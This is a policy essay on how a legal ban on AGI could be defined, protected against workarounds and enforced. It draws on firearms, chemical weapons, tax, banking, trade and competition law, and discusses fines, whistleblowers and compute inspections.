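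Congress had defined assault weapons by features that were easy to see. The limit of ten rounds on new magazines had more to do with how many people a gun could kill, but people could keep and sell the millions of larger magazines already in circulation. In an evaluation for the Justice Department in 2004, the year the ban expired, the criminologist Christopher Koper found that the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons had fallen by between 17% and 72% across the six cities studied. But criminals kept using other guns with large magazines, which offset the decline at least through the late 1990s.

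A list of features for AGI could go wrong in the same way if legislators chose whatever was easiest to check. A model's weights are easy to count, for example, but a smaller model can be more capable than a larger one.

In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Congress's 1934 definition of a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a semiautomatic rifle slide back and forth as it recoils, so that the trigger repeatedly hits the shooter's finger and the gun fires hundreds of rounds a minute. A gunman used rifles with bump stocks to kill dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had decided that many such devices were legal, but in 2018 it classified them as machine guns.

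The court ruled six to three against the ATF. The majority examined the mechanism and concluded that the trigger functions separately for each shot, however fast the shots come. Justice Samuel Alito agreed, but added that the Congress of 1934 would probably have seen no important difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock, and that Congress could change the law. A law against AGI would run a similar risk if it defined the forbidden system by how it works. If a statute referred to "a neural network trained on more than 10^26 operations", a court might well refuse to apply it to an equally powerful system that worked some other way.

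The government did better in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), which concerned kits that buyers could assemble into guns at home. The kits had no serial numbers, and sellers did no background checks. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the ATF decided that some kits already counted as firearms under the Gun Control Act of 1968, which covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a bullet.

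The court agreed by seven votes to two. In one test, somebody who had never seen a particular kit used common tools and online videos to turn it into a working gun in 21 minutes. The court did not decide how much work would be too much, so there will be disputes about kits that take longer to build.

The two decisions differ mainly because the statutes are worded differently. Congress included unfinished weapons in the 1968 law, but its 1934 law defined a machine gun by what the trigger did. Legislators who want to cover an almost-finished AGI should therefore say so in the statute, because a regulator may not be able to add it later.

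### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, defines chemical weapons mainly by their purpose. It covers every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, unless a country intends it for a permitted purpose such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. Even then, the types and quantities must fit that purpose. Diplomats call this the general purpose criterion.

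The convention also has three lists of chemicals, but these mostly determine what countries must declare and what inspectors check. A chemical does not have to be on a list to be illegal as a weapon. Chlorine, for example, is not listed because water companies and factories use it everywhere, but international investigators concluded that the Syrian government broke the convention by dropping it on towns.

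The Soviet Union secretly developed Novichok nerve agents from the 1970s, and they were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists when it took effect. In March 2018 somebody used one in Salisbury, England, to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after handling a perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Nobody could plausibly argue that the attack was legal just because the chemical was unlisted. Member countries agreed to add Novichok agents to the lists in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020.

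Two months later, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. The convention's inspectors found a nerve agent in his blood that resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the lists. If the convention had relied only on its lists, its members would have had to start the process again.

The permitted purposes, which include law enforcement (including riot control), have caused more difficulty. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-like gas into a Moscow theater to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Countries disagreed for years about whether such uses were legal. In 2021 the convention's members decided that using drugs of this kind as an aerosol was not consistent with law enforcement. Covering every chemical also doesn't help identify who has made one in secret, such as the nerve agent used to poison Sergei and Yulia Skripal in 2018.

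### What would work for AGI?

The Chemical Weapons Convention's combination of a broad ban and a specific list is probably the best of these models for a law on AGI. A list makes it clear what companies have to do, but people can design around it within weeks. A similarity test covers products that nobody has invented yet, but experts will fight over each one. A test based on purpose covers the most, but somebody has to prove the purpose.

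As techniques changed, the regulator could update the list of projects that developers must report, and an unlisted project would not automatically be allowed. If the 2022 export rule had worked this way, Nvidia could not have assumed that the H800 was legal just because its transfer speed was below 600 gigabytes a second. Trade and tax law use more general rules against such schemes.

Regulators could also copy the convention by using types and quantities as evidence, so they would not need a written admission that a company was building AGI. A factory that claims to make pesticide would look suspicious if it held far more of a nerve agent ingredient than it needed. So would a company that said it was building a coding assistant but trained it with a hundred times the usual compute, then had it design its own successor.

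The Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose test would need a large change to work for AGI. It allows people to make toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, and almost every developer says it wants AGI for peaceful purposes. If an AGI law made the same exception, it would permit most of the projects it was supposed to stop. The law would have to ban building AGI for any purpose, even curing cancer, which would make the definition of AGI much more important.

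A similarity test could help with this if Congress named an existing model and required approval for anything substantially more capable. Experts would argue about "substantially", as they did about AET, but they could at least run both models on the same tests.

Speed is a more serious difference. The US government took a year to respond to the A800, but it could still restrict the next shipment. A British official can ban a new drug after it has killed someone. Those delays do harm, but they leave regulators time to try again. A developer that finds a gap in a ban on AGI may need to use it only once. It can also change a training run faster than Nvidia can change a chip, and it doesn't have to advertise the result to customers, so the regulator may not learn that the gap exists.

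AGI should be easier to control than drugs in one respect, because the few companies that can train the most capable models have offices, employees and shareholders. Street dealers can ignore a ban that puts shops out of business, as British dealers did after 2016, but OpenAI and Google could not easily move their work underground. They would be more likely to have their lawyers look for a lawful way to continue. The wording of an AGI ban therefore matters more than the wording of a drug law, at least until building AGI becomes cheap enough for people with less to lose.

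## Can the law forbid getting round the law?

Legislators cannot foresee every way around a ban, but they can also forbid getting around it. Such an anti-circumvention rule may make the workaround itself illegal, or it may require courts to ignore the workaround and treat the company as if it had openly done what the law forbids. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would punish people who try to get around it. How well that would work depends on what the government must prove and how clearly honest companies can tell what is forbidden.

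### Tax

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another firm, and she wanted to sell the shares and keep the money. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed a large tax on them as a dividend. Instead she set up a new company, had the old one transfer the shares to it, and dissolved the new company six days after creating it, which left her with the shares. Her plan met every condition in the law's definition of a reorganization, which Congress taxed more lightly than a dividend.

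The Supreme Court ruled against Gregory anyway in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). It accepted that people may lower their taxes by any lawful means, whatever their motive, but concluded that she hadn't done what Congress meant by a reorganization, because the new company never did any business.

American courts developed this reasoning into the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. The taxpayer generally has to prove its right to a deduction. A company that fails the test faces a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if it did not adequately disclose the transaction (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026, *Economic Substance Has Drawn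 Renewed IRS Attention*). Intent matters to the second part of the test, but a company can't escape the penalty by showing that it acted in good faith.

The telecommunications company Liberty Global tested the limits of the doctrine with a plan it called Project Soy, which went through 16 versions. In 2018 it wanted to transfer its stake in a Belgian company to its British parent, but the transfer would produce a taxable gain of $2.4 billion. It first rearranged the Belgian business in three steps that created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. A mismatch in the 2017 tax law left those earnings untaxed, and Liberty Global used them to claim a deduction that eliminated the gain.

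The Treasury tried to close the gap with a retroactive regulation in 2019, but a district court struck it down because the Treasury had not asked for public comments first. The same court then rejected the deduction under the economic substance doctrine. In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit agreed, even though the government did not dispute that the plan followed the tax code's wording. The general rule worked after the specific regulation had failed, but it was slow, with the appeals court ruling more than seven years after the sale.

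Liberty Global had conceded that its first three steps failed both parts of the test, and argued only that the doctrine wasn't relevant to them. Judges disagree about how to decide whether it is relevant. The appeals court found that it was because the company was seeking a benefit that Congress had not intended. In another case, the US Tax Court had ruled that judges must decide whether the doctrine is relevant before applying the two-part test, according to Baker McKenzie's *Tax Court holds that relevancy determination is required to apply Section 7701(o)*. A company may therefore be unable to predict which transactions the doctrine covers, let alone whether they pass the test.

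Britain's general anti-abuse rule, which took effect in 2013, gives taxpayers more protection. It applies when saving tax was one of the main purposes of an arrangement and the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". So a judge who dislikes a scheme must still let it stand if another sensible person could think it reasonable. HMRC, the tax authority, must first consult an independent panel of experts. If the case goes to court, HMRC has to prove that the scheme is abusive, and the court must take the panel's opinion into account.

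The panel published its first opinion in 2017, on a scheme that paid people in gold bullion, and has sided with HMRC in nearly all its opinions since. HMRC's estimates of the tax it loses to avoidance have fallen since 2013, but the anti-abuse rule probably explains only part of the fall. In 2014 Parliament let HMRC demand the disputed tax from users of many avoidance schemes before a court had ruled, so those users no longer gained by delaying the case. A law on AGI could similarly require a developer to stop work while it disputes whether its project is legal.

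### Splitting bank deposits

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer could once avoid a report by making several smaller deposits, so in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split up, or "structure", a transaction for that purpose.

Two years later, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in Reno, Nevada. He returned to the casino with $100,000 in cash, but learned that the casino would have to report the payment. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks, where he bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. A jury convicted him of structuring.

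In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The law punished people who violated it "willfully", so prosecutors had to prove that he knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the banks' duty to report and tried to avoid it. The majority thought people might split deposits for fairly innocent reasons, such as fear that a bank's report would attract burglars. It also cited a 19th-century tax of two cents on checks for $20 or more. Someone who paid a $20 debt with two $10 checks owed no tax and broke no law.

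Congress responded later that year by removing the willfulness requirement from the structuring law, as Williams describes in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*. Prosecutors must still prove that a customer knew about the reporting rule and split the money to avoid it, but not knowing that splitting was a crime is no longer a defense. This is a sensible model for AGI laws, because a developer with a legal department will certainly know about a compute threshold but could claim it thought dividing its work was allowed.

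Even a rule that depends on intent can hurt honest businesses if officials act before proving that intent. The government could seize money without a conviction if it suspected someone of structuring it. In 2017 a Treasury inspector general reviewed a sample of these seizures by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and found that the money had come from legal sources in about nine out of ten cases. Congress restricted the practice in 2019.

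### Altered and newly developed imports

When a foreign company sells goods in the United States at unfairly low prices, the Commerce Department can order importers to pay an extra duty. Exporters then have a reason to change the product slightly to avoid the duty. American trade law lets the department extend the duty to products with minor alterations, usually after a domestic manufacturer complains. The department compares the products' physical characteristics, users, uses and sales channels, and considers how much the change cost. It doesn't need proof that the exporter meant to avoid the duty.

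A US anti-dumping duty applied to Mexican steel wire rod at least 5 millimeters thick. The steelmaker Deacero began shipping 4.75-millimeter rod. The US Commerce Department decided that this was a minor alteration and that the duty still applied, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision in 2016. A developer that stopped training at 95% of a compute threshold would be doing much the same thing, and a similar rule would let a regulator compare its model with those above the threshold.

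But in 1998 the same appeals court had refused to let the department use the rule on a type of steel pipe that the original order expressly excluded. If an AI law said that companies may train any model below 10^26 operations, a court could likewise refuse to let the regulator apply such a rule to those models. Legislators should say only that larger runs are illegal, and leave the regulator free to examine smaller ones.

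A separate rule covers products that nobody sold when the department investigated the original goods. A 1986 duty on Chinese candles applied to those made of petroleum wax. Twenty years later, the department extended it to newer candles that contained more vegetable wax than petroleum wax, and the appeals court agreed in 2010. A similar rule would be useful in a law on AGI, because developers keep inventing training methods that the legislature could not have described.

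Trade rules create more uncertainty for honest firms than the structuring law does, because a company can owe the duty without having tried to avoid it. In 2022 the Commerce Department began investigating whether Chinese companies were finishing solar panels in Southeast Asia to escape American duties. Many American solar projects stalled because buyers didn't know what they would owe, and President Biden suspended any new duties for two years. In 2023 the department found that five of the eight companies it examined were circumventing the duties and three were not.

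### Apple's App Store

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 regulates "gatekeepers", very large technology companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. A company normally qualifies if it passes thresholds for users and for revenue or market value. Article 13 forbids companies to split up their services to stay below the thresholds, and lets the European Commission designate a company that does so as a gatekeeper anyway.

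Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids gatekeepers from undermining their duties through contracts, technical choices, interface design or any other behavior. This ban depends on the behavior's effect, so the Commission doesn't have to prove a bad motive. Under Article 8, a gatekeeper must be able to show that it complies. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million under the act for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

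Apple has fought over similar restrictions in the United States, where no rule like Article 13 applied. In 2021, in a case brought by the game company Epic Games, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to stop banning app developers from including buttons and links to other ways of paying. After losing its appeals, Apple allowed the links in January 2024 but charged 27% on purchases made through them, compared with its usual 30% on purchases inside apps.

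Processing a payment cost developers more than the remaining 3%, so they would lose money by using the links. Apple also required "buttons" with no visible outline and showed customers a full warning before they left the app. Its employees had discussed how to make the warning "scarier". The judge found no evidence that any developer had used the links and paid the 27%. In April 2025 she held Apple in contempt for disobeying a court order.

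The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the contempt finding that December. In its opinion, reprinted in the appendix to Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the court acknowledged that the original order did not mention commissions. But it pointed out that prohibiting something can mean severely hindering it, and held that a company can be in contempt for violating the spirit of an order. Otherwise a judge would have to issue a new order for each new scheme. The court overturned the judge's ban on all commissions, however, because a smaller one might be legal.

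Epic had to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Apple's bad faith counted against it, but the main test was objective. A company has a defense if it reads an order honestly and reasonably, but honesty alone generally isn't enough.

Apple asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision, arguing that courts should punish only conduct that an order clearly forbids. It calls the Ninth Circuit's approach an "amorphous, know-it-when-you-see-it inquiry". On June 30, 2026, the justices agreed to decide whether violating an order's spirit can be contempt, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments* (2026) reports that the Justice Department takes no position on who should win but agrees with Apple about the standard.

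Epic filed its reply in November. Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'* quotes Epic's warning that Apple's standard would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole". *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Spotify also support the contempt ruling. The court has not yet decided the case.

If Apple wins, any judge who orders a developer to stop building AGI will have to describe the forbidden conduct very precisely, and the developer will be freer to try whatever the order omits. Congress could reduce the damage by putting a rule like Article 13 in the statute. The government could then accuse the developer of breaking the law, even if the developer had obeyed the order.

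### Why copyright law also bans tools

Film and music companies use digital locks to stop people from copying their work. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans breaking locks that control access to a work. It also bans supplying tools for breaking the locks, because a studio could not sue everyone who copied a film at home, and there are far fewer suppliers than users. A tool is illegal if its maker designed it mainly for breaking locks, if it has little other commercial use, or if someone markets it for that purpose. A copyright owner who sues doesn't have to show that anyone used the tool to infringe copyright.

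In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, software that unlocked DVDs. Film studios sued a magazine that had published it online and won, but by then copies were all over the internet. The ban on such tools probably works better against businesses that sell them openly than against free software.

The act has also discouraged legitimate research. In 2001 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten withdrew a paper on weaknesses in music protection after the recording industry warned that publishing it could bring a lawsuit. He presented the work later that year. The act has exceptions for some security research, and the Librarian of Congress can add exemptions every three years, but these mostly cover people who break digital locks rather than those who supply the tools.

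A ban on AGI could similarly apply to people who sell software or legal schemes designed mainly to get around it. Britain already fines advisers who enable abusive tax schemes. Most training software would be legal under the copyright tests, as it should be, because it has many ordinary uses. The ban would also need a clear exception for researchers who look for gaps to report them.

### Three training projects and one model

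Suppose a law forbids training a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer trains three models with 9 × 10^25 operations each and later merges them into one. The total is 2.7 × 10^26 operations, but merging the models takes very little computing. The developer says that each training run was lawful and that the statute contains nothing about merging.

The merged model might be worse than one trained in a single run of the same total size, but we assume it is as capable as the models the legislature wanted to ban. The table shows how each rule would probably treat the developer if Congress adapted it to AI.

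| Rule | What someone would have to prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Economic substance (US tax) | The developer must show that dividing the work had a real effect and a substantial purpose besides avoiding the limit | Illegal if a court judges the whole plan and finds no such purpose |
| General anti-abuse rule (UK tax) | The regulator must show that nobody could reasonably consider the plan reasonable | Legal if merging models is normal practice |
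| Ban on structuring (banking) | Prosecutors must show that the developer knew the limit and divided the work to avoid it | Illegal from the first project, if they can prove the purpose |
| Minor alterations (trade) | The regulator must show that the merged model is much like a forbidden one | Illegal, but only after the merger |
| Article 13 (EU competition law) | The regulator must show that the plan undermines the limit, and the developer must be able to demonstrate compliance | Illegal whatever the motive |
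| Contempt (*Epic v. Apple*) | Clear and convincing evidence that the plan violates an existing court order | Contempt under the Ninth Circuit's approach, but probably not under Apple's |
| Ban on tools (copyright) | Someone supplied a tool designed or sold mainly for getting around the limit | No effect on the developer, but the supplier could be liable |

The result of the economic substance test could depend on whether a court considers the training projects together. Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* explains that the dissenting judge in the Liberty Global case would have examined each step separately, and found that the first three were basic business transactions. Under that approach, each training project would look like an ordinary training run. The statute should therefore require courts to judge connected projects as a whole.

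An honest developer might train one model for programmers, one for biologists and one for customer service before a researcher discovers that merging them works well. The structuring rule would not apply, because nobody divided the work to avoid the limit, but the trade rule would still forbid the merged model.

The trade rule is better for AGI, since the model is just as dangerous whatever the developer intended. But it would be unfair to imprison the researcher for an unexpected discovery. Congress could ban the merged model regardless of intent and reserve criminal penalties for developers that divided their work to get round the ban.

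Most of these rules let a regulator act only after a merger, which might take a few hours, and by then it may be too late. The structuring rule could apply earlier, but only if prosecutors had evidence of the plan. A simpler fix is to require approval before a developer combines models whose total training compute exceeds the limit. Counting the compute of every model that contributed to the final one, as the EU does for distilled models, would also cover the merger. Neither fix needs a general rule against circumvention, which is most useful for schemes that nobody has thought of yet.

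### Do these rules give officials too much power?

In August 2026 the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the Liberty Global case, though three judges voted to rehear it. Judge Allison Eid objected in her dissent (*Liberty Global v. United States*, 2026) that the court's test leaves too much to courts and the government. If a transaction can be illegal because Congress did not intend its result, a taxpayer can't learn the law by reading it. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation, an advocacy group, argues in *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* that many innocent economic decisions have some tax motive.

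This objection is serious for AI too. Almost every developer tries to use less compute, and a regulator that disliked a company could call ordinary efficiency circumvention. Officials could also favor companies with better political connections. A small developer might abandon a legal project because it could not afford lawyers to defend it.

One reply is to let companies ask in advance whether a plan would be allowed. Tax authorities give advance rulings on many questions, but the IRS ordinarily refuses to rule on whether a transaction has economic substance, and HMRC has no formal clearance procedure for the general anti-abuse rule. Tax officials have reason to worry that companies would use the answers to find out how far they could go.

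An AI regulator would have fewer companies to deal with than a tax authority, and more reason to answer their requests for rulings, because it needs to hear about doubtful projects before they start. It could limit each ruling to the project the company described, and withdraw it if the project changed or turned out to be more capable than expected. It could also copy the tax code's lower penalty for disclosed transactions, to give developers a reason to explain their plans. These rulings would work much like licences, but only companies with doubtful projects would need them.

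An expert panel like Britain's could restrain a regulator that wanted to stretch the rule. HMRC's success before the British panel may mean that the panel is too friendly to it, but HMRC also has a good reason to bring only its strongest cases. Independent members would be harder to find for an AI panel, since many of the best-qualified people work for developers or own shares in them. The law would also have to require the developer to pause while the panel deliberates, with a short deadline for the panel so that the delay doesn't become a ban.

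Safe harbours, which are precise descriptions of conduct that is always legal, would help small companies most. For example, the law could exempt any developer whose projects together use less than 10^24 operations a year. Companies will design projects to fit a safe harbour, so it should be far enough below the limit that even a very efficient project inside it is unlikely to be dangerous. It should also count the projects of companies that work together towards a single total. Otherwise, several developers could each stay inside the safe harbour and merge their models later.

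## Would detection and penalties be strong enough?

A ban with no gaps in its wording is still useless if companies would rather break it and pay the fine. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described the calculation that such a company would make. Let G be what it gains by breaking the law, F the penalty, and p the chance that the government catches and punishes it. A company that cares only about profit obeys when

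p × F > G

To deter a firm from breaking the law, the penalty has to exceed G/p, where G is the firm's gain from the violation and p is the probability of being caught. If the government catches one offender in four, the fine must be more than four times the gain.

### How large are today's fines?

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public shows $16.3 billion in revenue (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). That total covers the first half of 2026 (Blake, 2026, *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue*), so it comes to about $90 million a day.

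California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, depending on severity, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025). Anthropic takes in that much every 16 minutes. An analysis from the California Legislature shows that an earlier version of the bill allowed fines of $10 million, which is less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue.

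Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size breaks the law to release a model a month early, raising that month's revenue by 10%. Ignoring costs, it gains about $270 million. If the state has a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed $540 million to deter it. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, that would take more than 540 violations.

The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $33 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is about $1 billion, enough to deter the early release if the chance of detection is above 28%. But the EU uses the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing developer would face a much smaller fine than its current size suggests. Blake reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier.

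None of these fines is large enough to deter a company from building AGI. If the gain is $100 billion, the profit that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used as a test of AGI, a $1 billion fine takes away 1% of it even if the government catches every offender. If the government has a 50% chance of catching the company, the fine would have to exceed $200 billion to deter it. Blake reports that Anthropic has $112.4 billion in cash, so it might be unable to pay that much, and a larger fine would not further deter a company that already faces bankruptcy. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts the company's future commitments at $441 billion. Compared with that, a $1 billion fine looks like the cost of doing business that Hernandez warned about in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*.

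How a law counts violations can matter more than its maximum fine. In its suit against OpenAI, California seeks only $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications about its pelvic implants. SB 53 seems to leave open whether a developer that ignores its safety framework for a month has committed one violation or thirty. A ban could treat each day of an illegal training run, or each chip used in it, as a separate violation.

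### What the calculation leaves out

A company that breaks the law may also lose customers, investors and staff. Karpoff, Lee and Martin found in 2008 that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost more than seven times as much from damage to their reputations as from all legal penalties. But an earlier study by Karpoff and colleagues found no such loss for companies that broke environmental laws. Investors and customers seem to punish a company that cheats them much more than one that endangers strangers. An illegal AGI project would mainly endanger strangers, and its customers might like the product. Employees are probably a stronger constraint, because a developer depends on a fairly small number of researchers who could work elsewhere.

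Managers don't always want what is best for the company. An executive who might go to prison could refuse to run a project that would make shareholders rich. But one whose fortune depends on the share price might take a risk the company should avoid, especially if any fine would come years later.

Some people also want to build AGI for reasons other than profit. Anthropic has described its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. Someone who believes this about their own company, and expects a reckless rival to finish first otherwise, might consider almost any fine worth paying. A ban weakens this argument if it also stops the rival. Reliable detection therefore helps even companies that want to obey, because it lets them see that their competitors are obeying.

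### Do governments punish companies they depend on?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would punish violations by dissolving companies and imprisoning people. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The closest well-known case to a corporate death penalty is Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms. A jury convicted it in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. The fine was only $500,000, but clients had been leaving since prosecutors announced the charge, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had never worked on the Enron account. In 2005, when little of the firm remained, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because of faulty jury instructions.

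After Andersen, federal prosecutors used deferred prosecution agreements much more often. Under such an agreement, the company pays a penalty and promises to reform, and if it keeps its promises, prosecutors drop the charge. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2014 and found that prosecutors had charged individual employees in only about a third of the cases.

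The fear of another Andersen may be exaggerated. Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none. But the fear still affects decisions about whether to prosecute. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop Mexican drug traffickers from laundering money through it. It paid about $1.9 billion, roughly five weeks' profit, and avoided a trial. A House committee reported in 2016 that senior Justice Department officials had overruled staff who wanted to prosecute, partly because they worried about the effect on the financial system.

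Governments have similar reasons to protect AI developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Justice Department settled with Boeing, a major defense contractor, a second time even after finding that it had broken the first settlement. Officials who see AI as a race with China would also be reluctant to dissolve a leading American developer. If the government is afraid to use a penalty, p is low however large F is. Legislators could make such a penalty easier to use by letting a court transfer a developer's ordinary products to another company, so that punishing the developer would not harm its customers.

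### Penalties for people, models and chips

Prosecutors can punish an executive without closing the company. American food and drug law makes managers criminally responsible for violations they had the authority to prevent, even if they did not know about them. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *United States v. Park* (1975), in which a supermarket company's president was fined $250 over rats in a warehouse. Later defendants have gone to jail, including two executives of an Iowa egg company who each received three months after a salmonella outbreak in 2010. Prosecutors did not claim the two had known the eggs were contaminated.

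An AI law could require a named executive to certify the compute used in each large training run and to have the power to stop it. It would be fairer to reserve long prison terms for executives who knowingly break the law, with lighter penalties for those who should have prevented a violation. The rule would also give executives a personal reason to find out what the latest model can do, which is useful if others at the company would rather not know.

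Deleting the model changes the calculation in a different way. If the company loses its gain whenever the government catches it, it profits only when it escapes. It should then obey when

p × F > (1 − p) × G

The table applies both formulas to a gain of $100 billion.

| Chance of catching the company | Fine needed if it keeps the model | Fine needed if it loses the model and all the gains |
|---|---|---|
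| 10% | $1,000 billion | $900 billion |
| 50% | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| 90% | $111 billion | $11 billion |

Deleting the model adds little deterrence when detection is poor, but when detection is good it cuts the necessary fine tenfold. In practice, a regulator could not take back everything the company had gained. The company might have earned money from the model, used it to design a successor or trained smaller models on its outputs. The Everalbum order discussed earlier covered models developed from misused photos, and an AGI law would need similar wording for models developed from a forbidden one, though the researchers would still remember how they had built the original.

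Taking away a developer's chips would make it harder to start again. The US government used this kind of penalty in 2018, when it barred American suppliers from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for seven years. ZTE had already admitted illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, and had then lied about disciplining the employees responsible. It stopped its main operations within a month. President Trump intervened, and the government lifted the ban that July after ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. Cutting off chips can shut a company down faster than a trial can, but that may also lead a government to lift the penalty.

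### Whistleblowers

All these penalties depend on someone discovering a violation, and employees usually know first. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report problems, with monthly updates on any investigation. But a whistleblower who sues over retaliation can win only an injunction and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). An injunction might restore someone's job but would not compensate them for losing shares worth millions.

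Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who reasonably believe their employer has broken a law. Under today's disclosure rules, a company can do many dangerous things legally. A ban would help whistleblowers, because an engineer who reported an AGI project would be reporting a crime.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. They allege that the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers warn that the firings could have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open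 letter*). The firings could have this effect whichever side is right, because researchers can't easily tell in advance whether the company would treat a disclosure as whistleblowing or a leak. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

Rewards might persuade more people to come forward. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth over $1 million, and in 2023 it paid one person almost $279 million. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied corporate frauds in the United States between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries.

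Paying whistleblowers a percentage of the fine would achieve little under SB 53, since even 30% of its largest fine is $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year. A better law would pay a fixed amount for evidence of a forbidden project, or base the reward on the cost of the project's computing. It would also have to protect people who take documents to a regulator, because a company's confidentiality rules will cover almost all the evidence of a violation.

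### Chip records and resident inspectors

An inspector can also check how a company has used its chips. The company has logs of how many chips it has and what jobs they run, and a regulator could compare those logs with sales records and electricity use. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could check whether a declared training run took place.

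These records would have to be nearly complete. A run of 10^26 operations could take about 29 days on 100,000 chips, or about three days on a million, so an inspector who had accounted for 11 months of the year could still have missed a forbidden run. Inspectors also cannot tell from logs what a model is capable of, so logs are more useful for enforcing a compute limit than a ban based on abilities.

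Other regulators put people on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and federal bank examiners work full-time inside the largest banks. They can see things that never appear in a report, and the law gives them access whether or not the company agrees.

Regulators still miss problems, sometimes because they fail to act on information they have. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had let the owner postpone an inspection, partly to spare it the cost, according to the agency's inspector general. At Wells Fargo, examiners learned in 2010 of 700 employee complaints about abuses of sales targets but did not follow them up properly. The bank's staff went on opening accounts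 that customers had not asked for, and the scandal became public only in 2016.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic used the bank comparison in October 2026 when it gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of how its models work. METR can say publicly whether it thinks each removal is justified.

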